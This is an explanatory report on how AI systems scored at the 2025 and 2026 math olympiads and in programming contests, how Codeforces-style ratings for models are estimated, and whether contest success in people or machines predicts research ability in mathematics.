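Problem 6 had no path like this. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. A simple arrangement needs 4,048 tiles, and the correct answer is 2,112. No language model found that number or proved that fewer tiles won't do. An OpenAI researcher said that the company's model at least indicated that it didn't have the answer.

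### How much the 2025 gold showed

Epoch AI concluded that the contest had revealed little about new capabilities. This could look like the habit of downgrading a test once a machine has passed it, particularly as the score had surprised Epoch AI. Before the contest, Epoch AI gave a 60% chance that some language model would solve at least three problems and a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6 or produce a creative solution, but two models solved problem 3.

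But the same forecast came with the caveat that a medal's meaning would depend on the particular problems, and that even gold from AlphaProof might show nothing new. Problem 3 is normally one of the two hardest, but in 2025 it was of medium difficulty. The 5% forecast was about hard problems, and the contest had only one, which every system failed. So Epoch AI was probably right that the gold wasn't evidence of harder or more creative reasoning than models had already shown.

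The gold was much better evidence of reliability, as Epoch AI itself pointed out. Each company submitted one proof per problem, and all ten proofs were free of logical gaps. A system whose proofs were complete 80% of the time would get all five right in about one contest in three, and at 95% it would do so in about three in four. MathArena had found that the best public model's attempts at problems 4 and 5 fell short because of fairly minor logical errors, so reliability accounted for much of the gap between the public models and gold. No program can check proofs in ordinary language the way Lean checks formal ones, though human experts largely agree on whether such a proof is valid. Learning to meet a standard that experts agree on but programs can't check this way could be useful far outside mathematics.

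This is also why it matters whether OpenAI used a general method. The company said that its system was not built for the IMO and relied on general-purpose techniques. If so, the same techniques might improve other work that experts can judge but programs can't. The contest couldn't test this claim, because either a general or a specialised method could produce five correct proofs. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, later reported gold-level performance from the public Gemini 2.5 Pro using a scaffold but no extra training. That makes it more plausible that a specialised system wasn't needed, although the underlying model may still have been trained on many contest problems.

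### What the perfect scores add

The 2026 problems were a better test. Gold required only 29 points, compared with 35 the year before, and seven of the 666 students scored a perfect 42. The median scores on the six problems were 7, 1, 0, 7, 2 and 0. The UK team finished equal eighth and had one perfect scorer, but its other members scored a total of 1 point on problem 3 and 4 points on problem 6, according to figures from the British Mathematical Olympiad. Very strong students therefore mostly couldn't solve problems 3 and 6, but neither seems to have been as hard as the tiling problem, since seven students solved all six problems.

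Problem 3 of 2026 is close to what Epoch AI had wanted from the year before, a hard problem somewhat easier than the tiling one but requiring similar skills. Two players divide a stick of length 1. The first marks up to n points on it, the second marks up to n more, and someone cuts the stick at every mark. The players then take turns choosing pieces, with the first player starting. The task is to find the largest share that the first player can guarantee. Chen gives the answer as

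$$\frac{2^n}{2^{n+1}-1}$$

The first player guarantees this share by marking segments in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2ⁿ. With n = 1, the segments are one third and two thirds of the stick, and the guaranteed share is two thirds.

To show that the first player can't do better, Chen considers every way of choosing some of the n + 1 segments. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ choices, counting the empty one, and each has a total length between 0 and 1, so two of the totals must differ by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). The second player lays these two groups of segments side by side and cuts them to match, so that nearly everything comes in equal pairs, which the players share. The first player's lead is then no more than the difference between the groups. A separate argument shows that the doubling ratio always secures this lead. Many people tried a simpler strategy, in which the second player keeps cutting the longest piece,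 either in half or so that one part matches the second-longest piece. Chen gives a stick for which this fails with n = 5. It's hard to see how a system could solve this problem just by trying the obvious thing at each step.

Full marks in 2026 therefore show that language models can solve IMO problems that nearly all the contestants fail to solve. A score of 35 points in 2025 could not show this. Opus 5 solved every problem in all four attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

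The results lower down the scale are a good illustration of how coarse a medal is. The coding-tool company Cline tested eight models on the 2026 problems, with other AI models as markers, in Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). Five of the results were:

| Model | Points on problems 1 to 6 | Total | Cost of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
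| Claude Fable 5 | 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7, 4, 7, 7, 7, 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7, 4, 3, 7, 7, 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7, 0, 0, 7, 7, 0 | 21 | $2.39 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, passed the gold cut-off for 12 cents. But it fully solved only problems 1, 4 and 5, the same three as GLM 5.2, and got the other nine of its 30 points from partial credit. IMO markers award partial credit sparingly, and with two fewer points it would have got silver. Cline also ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem, and the 12 cents doesn't include the other attempts. Keeping the best score is more generous than Tao's example of a leader handing in the best of six answers, because the leader has to choose before seeing the marks.

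Students can win the same medal by solving different problems. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) shows two teammates who both won gold with 29 points. One solved problem 3 and scored nothing on problem 2, and the other did the reverse. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points without solving either problem.

The 2026 IMO scores barely distinguish the top models. AI markers deducted only one point from Fable 5, which could easily be noise, and RedNote's lightest model scored 42, the same as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet models with equal IMO scores have had different results in research.

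## What a competitive-programming rating measures

A Codeforces rating has no maximum, so it can distinguish between strong entrants who would all get the maximum score of 42 on an olympiad. But the rating is estimated from many contests, and for an AI model it also depends on assumptions about how the model took part. Different assumptions can change the rating by hundreds of points.

### The formula

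Ratings on an Elo scale predict who will beat whom. The expected chance that an entrant rated R beats an opponent is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opponent}} - R)/400}}$$

The chance that one contestant beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and every 400 points of advantage multiply the odds of winning by ten. Codeforces rates its problems on the same scale, so a person rated 2,000 has an even chance of solving a 2,000-rated problem at first sight, according to *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025). For an entrant rated 2,700 facing a 3,000-rated problem, the odds against solving it are 10^(300/400) to 1, or about 5.6 to 1, which is a chance of about 15%.

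In November 2024, a rating of about 1,600 was enough to beat 90% of rated users, and about 2,160 was enough to beat 99%. Percentiles depend on which users are counted. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) puts a rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, while Quan and colleagues put almost the same rating at the 31st. Comparing ratings is therefore safer than comparing percentiles.

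### Rating a model that never entered

People earn a rating by competing in contest rounds. Developers usually test a model on past rounds instead and work out which rating would explain its results. CodeElo, a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, does this in six steps.

1. Take recent rounds, so that the models are unlikely to have trained on them. The team used 54 rounds from May to November 2024.
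2. Ask the model for a C++ program for each problem. A bot submits the program to Codeforces, so the site's own hidden tests and time limits apply. The model has up to eight attempts.
3. Calculate the model's score for the round. Wrong attempts before a correct one cost points as usual, but the team assumes that the model answers within the first minute and takes off nothing for time.
4. Find the place m that this score would have earned among the n people in the round, who have ratings r₁ to rₙ.
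5. Find the rating r that satisfies

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r - r_i)/400}}$$

6. Average r over all the rounds.

Each term in the sum is the chance that one person beats an entrant rated r, so the sum is roughly the place that entrant should expect. Suppose 1,000 people, all rated 1,500, enter a round and the model comes 100th. Each of them must have had about a 10% chance of beating it, which makes r about 1,880. If solving one more problem had lifted the model to 50th, r would have been about 2,010.

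A rating from a single round is very noisy. Most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points between rounds, but averaging over 54 rounds reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points.

A model's average rating still depends on which rounds the tester picks. OpenAI's o1-mini had an overall CodeElo rating of 1,578, but its rating was 1,197 in rounds open to everyone and 1,906 in Division 3, which is for people rated up to 1,600. CodeElo left out Division 1, the hardest, because most models couldn't solve even its easiest problems. OpenAI tested its own models only on Division 1 rounds, so its figures and CodeElo's aren't directly comparable.

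The assumption about speed also favours the model. Under the scoring formula for standard rounds, a person who solves a problem in the last minute gets only about half its points, while CodeElo gives the model all of them. That was reasonable for models that answered in about a minute, but it would inflate the rating of a system that worked on one problem for hours.

Extra attempts help even more, and the penalties do little to offset this on hard problems. Seven wrong submissions deduct 350 points, which is most of the value of a 500-point problem but only 14% of a 2,500-point one. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the rating of OpenAI's o4-mini, on its medium setting, rose from 1,793 with one attempt per problem to 2,334 with ten. They rated the model's high setting at 2,116 with one attempt and no tools, whereas OpenAI had reported 2,719 for o4-mini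 with several attempts and a terminal for running code. By the Elo formula, an entrant rated 2,116 has a 3% chance of solving a 2,700-rated problem, and one rated 2,719 has a 53% chance. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the terminal explained most of the gap of about 400 points that remained after ten attempts. That seems plausible, because a model that can run its program on the sample inputs will catch many mistakes before submitting.

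A model's rating also depends on the programming language it uses. The models that Quan and colleagues tested in both C++ and Python all got higher ratings in C++, which runs faster, but nearly all models used Python more than 95% of the time when no language was specified.

### From AlphaCode to the 2026 finals

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) generated up to a million candidate programs for a problem and submitted ten of them. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, solved nearly twice as many problems and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering, and the ratings it reported rose quickly:

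| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without this training | 808 |
| o1-preview | 1,258 |
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, with more training on programming | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the sample tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi, with its full method for choosing submissions | 2,214 |
| o3, early version | 2,724 |

Three of these rows describe the same model, and better selection among its programs raised its rating by about 400 points. Selection also mattered at the 2024 IOI, where OpenAI ran o1-ioi during the contest under the students' time and submission limits. For each problem, the system wrote thousands of programs, ran them on inputs it had generated, grouped the programs whose outputs agreed, and submitted 50 from the groups it ranked highest. It scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156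 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the score would have been 362, just above the gold cut-off, so the model could already write programs good enough for gold but couldn't reliably identify them.

OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems, and it scored 396 with 50 submissions and a much simpler way of choosing them. The model had learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow but simple program as well as a fast one and comparing their outputs.

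In 2025 an OpenAI system won gold at the IOI, behind only five of the 330 students. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-level score on the same problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, by generating and sorting large numbers of programs. At the ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. The best human team solved 11 and Google's system 10, according to AiNews' *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*. GPT-5 solved 11 of OpenAI's 12, and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission. An AI system at the 2026 finals, scheduled for mid-November in Dubai, could at best equal OpenAI's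 result by solving every problem.

OpenAI's entry in AtCoder's 2025 heuristic final ran on its own for ten hours and came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho (The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*). An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI later won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against 804 people, using $1,300 of computing.

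In July 2026 OpenAI won both AtCoder finals. The organisers of the heuristic contest had chosen a problem meant to suit people. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score in that contest. In the algorithm contest the system solved all five problems, including C and E, which nobody else solved, and scored 8,300 points. The best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300.

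Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system had typically solved every problem in under an hour in tests on past contests. In the algorithm final, it failed repeatedly on problem D before solving it after about three hours, and E took even longer (The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026)). Psyho saw this as a qualitative change, because earlier systems had either found a solution quickly or not found one at all.

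Xu Qiwen of China won the IOI in Tashkent that August with 498.27 points (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system from the chip company NVIDIA scored 535.4 on the same problems. The team ran the system during the contest under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students, though the IOI did not supervise the run. In each of five rounds, the system wrote at least 200 programs per problem, submitted ten, and used the subtask scores to guide the next round.

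Each student had one computer, while NVIDIA used up to 760 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. In five later runs, a more general version of the method averaged 522 points, and its lowest score, 495, was just below Xu's. On the 2025 IOI problems, where gold required 438 points, the general version of NVIDIA's larger model averaged 304 with one program per problem and 502 after five rounds of feedback.

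### Where the models were weak in 2025

LiveCodeBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, regularly adds new contest problems so that models can't have trained on them. Most of its problems come from AtCoder and LeetCode. Zheng and colleagues considered LeetCode's problems too easy and especially prone to contamination. Their benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, used 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI, collected before anyone had published solutions. Olympiad medallists labelled each problem by the kind of thinking it required.

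Some problems mainly require knowledge. In one, the program gets two strings of zeros and ones, up to a million digits long, and must find the smallest number of digits to change in the shorter string so that it appears inside the longer one. Comparing the strings digit by digit at every position can take 250 billion steps. A standard technique, the fast Fourier transform, counts the mismatches at all positions at once. An entrant who knows it needs to do little more than write the program correctly.

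Other problems depend on an observation. In *Colouring Game*, Alice and Bob take turns on a row of red and blue cells. Alice repaints two neighbouring cells white, at least one of which must be red. Bob does the same with blue, and the first player who can't move loses. The player whose colour has more cells at the start wins. If the numbers are equal, the result depends only on the lengths of the stretches where the colours alternate. Computing small cases gives a table of values that soon repeats every 34 entries. No standard technique leads directly to this pattern, but a program that uses it can handle half a million cells in about twenty lines of code.

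The models did well on problems that required knowledge or step-by-step derivation, but most fell below a rating of 1,500 on types that usually depend on an observation. Zheng and colleagues also compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the algorithm's logic and 25 fewer in coding it. They concluded that high scores came largely from accurate coding and tools, "not superior reasoning".

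Their best-known result was that every model scored 0% on hard problems, those rated above 3,000. The best model was rated 2,116, and the Elo formula gives an entrant with that rating a 0.6% chance of solving a 3,000-rated problem and less on anything harder, so a score of 0% is unsurprising. The differences between types of problem were more informative, because a single overall rating hides them. People's ratings varied less from type to type, so an overall rating is a better summary of a person than of a model.

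*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), published the same month, reports much better results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini reached medal level on problems from past contests, up to silver at the IOI and gold at the ICPC finals. Both results can be right, because the IOI gives partial credit, so an entrant can win a medal without fully solving the hardest problems, and models may have seen old contest problems in training.

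A small NVIDIA model released in 2026 is an even clearer case. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the model had a Codeforces rating of about 2,320 and solved 87% of LiveCodeBench but almost none of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. It still passed the 2025 IOI gold cut-off by one point when allowed up to 2,000 attempts per subtask.

Stronger models have since scored much higher on LiveCodeBench Pro. Ficek and colleagues found that GLM 5.2, which had solved only three of the 2026 IMO problems in Cline's test, solved 83.8% of the programming problems with one attempt each, averaged over all levels of difficulty. The AtCoder final is better evidence about the weakness that Zheng and colleagues found, because Psyho described its algorithm problems as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement, the kind that had defeated the models of early 2025. Zheng and colleagues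 were probably right about those models, but their diagnosis was out of date within about a year.

### What a contest program never has to do

Even the hardest AtCoder problem is an unusual programming task, because the entrant starts with an empty file and has no existing code to read or break. Working programmers spend much of their time finding out what other people's code does and why.

Contest problems also specify clearly what a program must do. Before a Codeforces round, a coordinator and typically two or more expert testers review each problem. The statement includes sample inputs and outputs and gives the maximum input size, which hints at which methods will be fast enough. A customer asking for a new feature rarely specifies it so exactly, and may want something different after seeing the result.

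Nobody has to maintain a contest program, so the score doesn't depend on whether a colleague could understand the code. Even heuristic contests provide an exact problem statement and automatic scoring.

OpenAI's early results only unevenly support the idea that the same training improves both contest ratings and these skills. Between GPT-4o and o1-preview, the Codeforces rating rose by 450 points and the share of multi-file project tasks completed at the first attempt rose by 10 percentage points. Between o1-preview and o1, the rating rose by another 415 points, but the share rose by only 3 percentage points. Training aimed at contests could further weaken the connection between ratings and these skills. Ficek and colleagues raised a small model's LiveCodeBench Pro score from 17.6% to 71.6%, mostly by training it on 1.2 million worked solutions to contest problems, and warned that their findings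 might not apply outside competitive programming.

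## The inference from contest ability to research ability, in people and in machines

Even an accurate contest score supports a forecast about research only with some further assumptions. People who treat an AI's gold medal as a sign that research ability is near usually take these assumptions from what they know about gifted teenagers. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The score reflects an ability to solve hard problems.
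2. In people, that ability goes with later success in research.
3. Whatever links the two in people also links them in machines.
4. Research needs mainly more of the same ability.

If all four premises are true, a high-scoring AI should either be good at research already or become good at it as the same ability improves. The argument from programming contests to software engineering has the same form. Someone who is 80% confident of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 41% confident of all four. If a premise is false, a medal is a poor reason to expect research ability, but a model might still become good at research by a route that no person takes.

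The claim that scores reflect problem-solving ability is well supported for recent contests. Claude Opus 5's four perfect attempts at the 2026 IMO problems are hard to explain without a real ability to solve such problems. Scores on old problems, which a model may have memorised, are weaker evidence, and so are ratings that depend heavily on the number of attempts.

### What became of the contestants

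The best data on people come from Agarwal and Gaulé (2018), in *Invisible Geniuses*. They traced the 4,710 people who took part in the IMO between 1981 and 2000, and recorded who earned a doctorate in mathematics, how much they published and how often others cited them. They also recorded who won a Fields Medal or spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which is an honour in the field. After allowing for differences between countries and between years, they found that each extra IMO point went with the following changes:

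| Outcome | All participants | The 1,023 with a mathematics doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics doctorate | +1 percentage point | – |
| Publications | +2.6% | +2% |
| Citations | +4.5% | +4% |
| Speaking at the Congress | +0.1 percentage points | +0.2 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | +0.03 percentage points | +0.07 percentage points |

These are large effects for a single point. A complete solution earns seven points, which corresponds to about 20% more publications, 36% more citations, and a 0.2 percentage point higher chance of a Fields Medal, which is about the average chance for the whole group. Among contestants who became mathematicians, high scorers still did better than the others (right-hand column), so they did not publish more only because more of them entered the profession.

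Points on problems 3 and 6, normally the hardest, predicted later success better than points on the other four. If something similar is true of machines, the perfect scores of 2026 are better evidence of research ability than the 2025 gold medals, which the systems won without solving the one hard problem.

A medal might also help a career directly, by raising a student's confidence or helping them get into a better university. To test this, Agarwal and Gaulé compared students who had just reached a medal cut-off with students who had just missed it. They found no sign that the better medal made a difference, although the estimates were imprecise. Even among gold medallists, those with more points went on to do better. Agarwal and Gaulé concluded that the scores reflect underlying talent, by which they mean a teenager's capacity to solve problems, whether innate or the result of practice.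 Their study therefore can't separate innate ability from the effects of practice.

The scores are still a poor guide to any one person's career, explaining only about 8% of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations (a correlation of about 0.28). Career choice presumably accounts for much of the rest, since 78% of the participants never took a doctorate in mathematics. Opportunity also matters. Compared with participants from rich countries who had the same score, those from low-income countries produced 35% fewer publications and were less likely to get a doctorate, by as much as if they had scored 15 points lower. The publication gap was much smaller among people who did get a doctorate, which suggests that contest ability leads to research mainly when someone gets the training.

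The association is much stronger at the very top. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, counted the winners of 126 major science prizes from 2010 to 2023. About one in 56 IMO gold medallists had won one, roughly 70 times the rate among former undergraduates of ten leading universities. That comparison overstates the association, because the university figures appear to include undergraduates in every subject. Agarwal and Gaulé made a fairer comparison, with people who took doctorates at the top ten mathematics departments, and found that IMO gold medallists were still fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal. Two of the four Fields Medallists in 2026 had IMO golds, according to the IMO's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026).

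An olympiad medal isn't necessary for a research career. Riehl missed the US team but became a tenured professor. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two critics of AI hype, pointed out in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025) that many top scorers became "competent but not stellar mathematicians". This is compatible with the figures above, since even at a rate of one in 56, nearly all gold medallists win no major prize. In mathematics, then, people's contest ability has a real but loose association with their research ability.

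### Norvig's remark about contest winners

There is less evidence on programming. Gold medallists at the IOI won science prizes at about 17 times the rate of the university alumni, but all IOI participants together had won only ten prizes, and these prizes don't reward building software. But in the best-known claim about software work, Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, said in a talk that winning programming contests was "a negative factor for performing well on the job", as *Berkson's paradox* (2015) quotes him. He attributed this to winners being used to finishing a solution fast and moving on.

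Norvig later withdrew the claim. He said the correlation had appeared in a small early data set and disappeared when Google gathered more data. Even if it had lasted, it would have been weak evidence, because Google could study only the people it had hired, and hiring can make two skills look negatively correlated when they aren't.

Suppose every applicant has a contest score and a job score, each from 0 to 100, and all combinations are equally common, so the two scores are unrelated. An employer hires everyone whose scores total at least 150, the rule *Berkson's paradox* uses for an imaginary university.

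| Contest score | Job score needed | Average job score of the people hired |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 or more | 95 |
| 80 | 70 or more | 85 |
| 100 | 50 or more | 75 |

Among the people hired, the best contestants are on average the worst at the job, because a weak contestant had to be excellent at the job to be hired, while a perfect contestant needed only a middling job score. The correlation between contest and job scores is zero among applicants and −0.5 among employees.

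The same thing can happen even when contest skill helps. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively* (2015) simulates applicants whose contest skill has a slight positive correlation with what matters at work. When the employer hires only on what matters, the correlation among employees stays positive, at almost 0.2. When the employer gives contests too much weight, the correlation turns negative. The employer would do better to give contests less weight than to count them against applicants.

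Google probably gave contest results too much weight in hiring. In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, Furrow (2017) recalls getting an internship there after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, no experience and a good finish in Google's own contest, Code Jam. He later became Code Jam's engineering lead, so he isn't neutral, but he also describes a problem separate from hiring. Google's model recorded only whether people listed a contest, so the winner of a major tournament got the same label as someone who lost an easy regional round. None of this shows that contest winners make good engineers. In software, the link between people's contest ability and their engineering ability is more untested than refuted.

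Doctoral programmes choose people partly for problem-solving and partly for other strengths, which should weaken the link between IMO scores and research among the students they admit. Agarwal and Gaulé found the link almost as strong in that group as among all IMO participants, so selection, if anything, makes the IMO results more convincing.

### Why the link may not carry over to machines

A teenager has limited time to prepare for contests, and much of what they learn while preparing is useful elsewhere. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the 2026 Fields medallists, got most of the problems wrong at his first Canadian olympiad, when he was 12. He then practised for five hours a day after school, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), and won IMO gold at 15. If he kept that up for three years, he spent about 5,500 hours, enough for fewer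 than 4,000 problems at the IMO's pace of an hour and a half each. He says that contests taught him to stick with a problem, the skill that has mattered most to him since. Evan Chen claims more broadly in *Against the research vs olympiads mantra* (2016) that the biggest benefits of mathematics contests "have nothing to do with math".

Models can practise far more than people can. Scott Aaronson noted in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English* that AlphaCode trained on tens of thousands of contest problems and millions of solutions to them. It still performed only about as well as a mediocre human contestant. A person who needed that much practice to reach that level would not look like a promising researcher.

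A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a score is the sum of general ability, g, and practice specific to contests, p, and that the two vary independently. The share of the variation in scores that comes from general ability is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{\operatorname{Var}(g)+\operatorname{Var}(p)}$$

The share is 80% if the standard deviation of p is half that of g, and 20% if it is twice that of g. Students all have roughly the same few years to prepare, so their scores may be closer to the first case. AI developers can train on a handful of contest problems or on millions, so the same score could mean quite different things for two models.

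The model leaves out the possibility that practice on contest problems itself raises general ability, which would favour the premise. There is some evidence that it does, since OpenAI's o3 learned during training to check a fast program against a slow, simple one, a technique that is useful well beyond contests.

The companies disclosed too little about the 2025 golds to establish how much of p there was. Google gave its model extra training on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions, and general tips on IMO problems. An OpenAI researcher said the company had done "very little IMO-specific work", though a colleague mentioned collecting and training on high-quality mathematical data. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* argues that Google's special preparation was orders of magnitude less than a contestant's. That seems right for the tips, but not obviously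 for the training, since neither company said how many problems its model had practised on.

Models can have one skill without another that usually accompanies it in people. Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that models' programming ratings varied more across problem types than people's did. If models' problem-solving ability is this uneven even within contests, there is little reason to assume it will extend to research just because it tends to in people.

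### Buzzard at Cambridge

In a discussion among Lean users on 19 July 2025, the day OpenAI announced its result, Kevin Buzzard remarked that he had arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and couldn't help the researchers there. Andy Jiang, who had started the thread, *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), had suggested that a model this good would already be useful in research, and Buzzard disagreed. He thought it "entirely unclear" whether progress on problems that need only school techniques would continue to problems that need a deep understanding of modern ideas, and called this a big open question on which he had no opinion.

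Buzzard did, however, become a research mathematician. His gold medal was a good sign of what he could do after years of training, though a poor sign of what he could do that autumn. The analogy suggests that AI will also take time to get from medals to research, but it is little help in forecasting how long, because models don't go through a degree and a doctorate.

As a new undergraduate, Buzzard mainly lacked knowledge of modern mathematics, whereas language models have already read a great deal of it. But they may not understand what they have read. In 2025, Riehl found that every model she asked made the same subtle mistake about a concept in her own field, higher category theory, even though the models were usually right on standard topics.

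Jiang had a different objection. Researchers sometimes run into small, self-contained questions about as hard as an IMO problem, and a gold medallist available at any hour could help with those, particularly if nobody had to worry about wasting the medallist's time. This is a good point even if the model never becomes a researcher, but it supports a more modest conclusion, that contest ability is useful to people who already know which questions to ask.

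### Solving problems and writing them

Former contestants organise and run many of the best olympiads, and that work includes writing new problems. In models, however, the ability to solve olympiad problems translates "poorly to being able to write good olympiad problems", according to Beckett Bradford, a high school student in New York, in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (2026), an article on the site Proofs and Prompts. Bradford grants that AI has arguably solved the IMO. Bradford once composed a problem and took about forty minutes to solve it, and GPT-6 found a much cleaner solution in about three minutes.

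This is one student's experience, and many medallists may be bad at writing problems too. But it is what one would expect if training on checkable answers had improved solving more than anything else, because a program can check whether an answer is correct more easily than whether a problem is interesting.

The premise that the link between contest ability and research ability in people carries over to machines is therefore the weakest considered so far. It may hold for one model and fail for another with the same contest score.

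It is still an open question whether research mainly requires more of the ability that contests test, and mathematicians with experience of both disagree. Gowers (2011), in *How do IMO Problems Compare with Research Problems?*, argues that there are fundamental differences beyond the more advanced subject matter. Smirnov (2011), in *How do Research Problems Compare with IMO Problems?*, uses examples to show similarities as well as differences. Tsimerman sees a close resemblance because both involve spending hours on one problem while almost certainly stuck. Yet even with a perfect IMO score, he felt intimidated for his first two years of graduate school, and his first paper seemed impossible to write. His adviser kept giving him problems he couldn't solve so that he would learn what made them hard.

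## What research mathematics requires beyond solving a set problem

A research mathematician has more to do than an olympiad contestant. The table splits the work into six parts, which overlap in practice.

| Part | At the IMO | In research |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | The Jury does this | The mathematician needs one worth months or years of work |
| Guessing the right statement | The problem supplies it, sometimes minus a value | The first guess is often false, or true but useless |
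| Building definitions and theory | School mathematics is enough | Existing concepts may not be |
| Finding a proof | One exists and is usually short | There may not be one |
| Checking it | Markers compare it with a scheme | Referees read it, or a program checks it |
| Explaining it | Only the markers need to follow it | Other people need to be able to use the ideas |

An IMO score mostly measures the ability to find a proof.

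### When the definitions are the hard part

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, argues that proving theorems was never the most important part of mathematics. His main example is his own Theorem 0.5, from a paper on a small area of algebra called Garside theory. He knew the theorem was true as soon as he conceived it, and once he had the right definitions, it was easy to state and took a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that there should be "something like Theorem 0.5" and inventing concepts that let him express it simply. He never submitted the paper to a journal, but his definitions appear in a 700-page book, and one of them was the key to his proof of a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation.

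Bessis thinks mathematicians give jobs and prizes for theorems because a person could hardly ever prove a major conjecture without a new concept. In this report's terms, the theorem was an indicator and the concept was the target. A machine that can find hard proofs without new concepts could prove famous conjectures and contribute few concepts, much as a machine could win medals without becoming a researcher.

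His own story also provides the best objection to this. He found that his most original idea was essentially equivalent to an existing construction in a distant branch of mathematics, and he concedes that a good language model might have spotted the similarity first. He calls the value of such unnoticed connections the Overhang, and expects it to be gigantic because a mathematician typically reads less than 0.1% of the literature in a career. A system that only recombines what it has read may therefore be able to do at least some of what feels like inventing a concept.

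### Generating, verifying and digesting a proof

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, instead divides problem-solving into producing, verifying and digesting proofs. He points out that aiming only to solve as many open problems as possible produces many wrong proofs. Any mathematician with a public email address receives supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Verification removes the wrong proofs but leaves correct ones that nobody understands. Mathematicians therefore also have to digest proofs, which means explaining, refereeing and publishing them, and eventually working them into textbooks in their most natural form. Tao considers the textbook stage the slowest and most valuable.

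Tao finds that AI's mathematical writing has nearly perfect grammar but often covers trivial points at length and new ideas too briefly. He also warns that too much polish can hurt, because an awkward passage in a human proof often shows the reader where the difficulty is. He suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

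Verification improved much faster in 2026. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), Tao reported in June that AI was finishing within hours the kind of formalisation task that had recently taken skilled volunteers weeks. By September, Lance Fortnow had written on his blog, Computational Complexity (2026), that Anthropic had put the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean and "hardly caused a stir". Mathematicians had begun using Lean to timestamp their claim to a theorem before writing an explanation of it.

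Tao's stages begin only when somebody has a claim to prove. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, asks where claims and concepts come from. One of his examples is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Before Turing could prove anything, he had to notice that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object. No olympiad problem requires anything like this, so the four AI results below are a better place to look for it.

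### The unit distance conjecture

Suppose someone places n points on a plane and counts the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. A finer grid does better. Since 5² = 3² + 4², each point in a large grid has 12 others at a distance of five steps. If each step is a fifth of a unit, the grid has about 6n unit pairs. Paul Erdős used larger numbers with many such representations and found grids whose count grows slightly faster than n, though more slowly than n^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1. In 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better:

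$$u(n) \le n^{1+o(1)}$$

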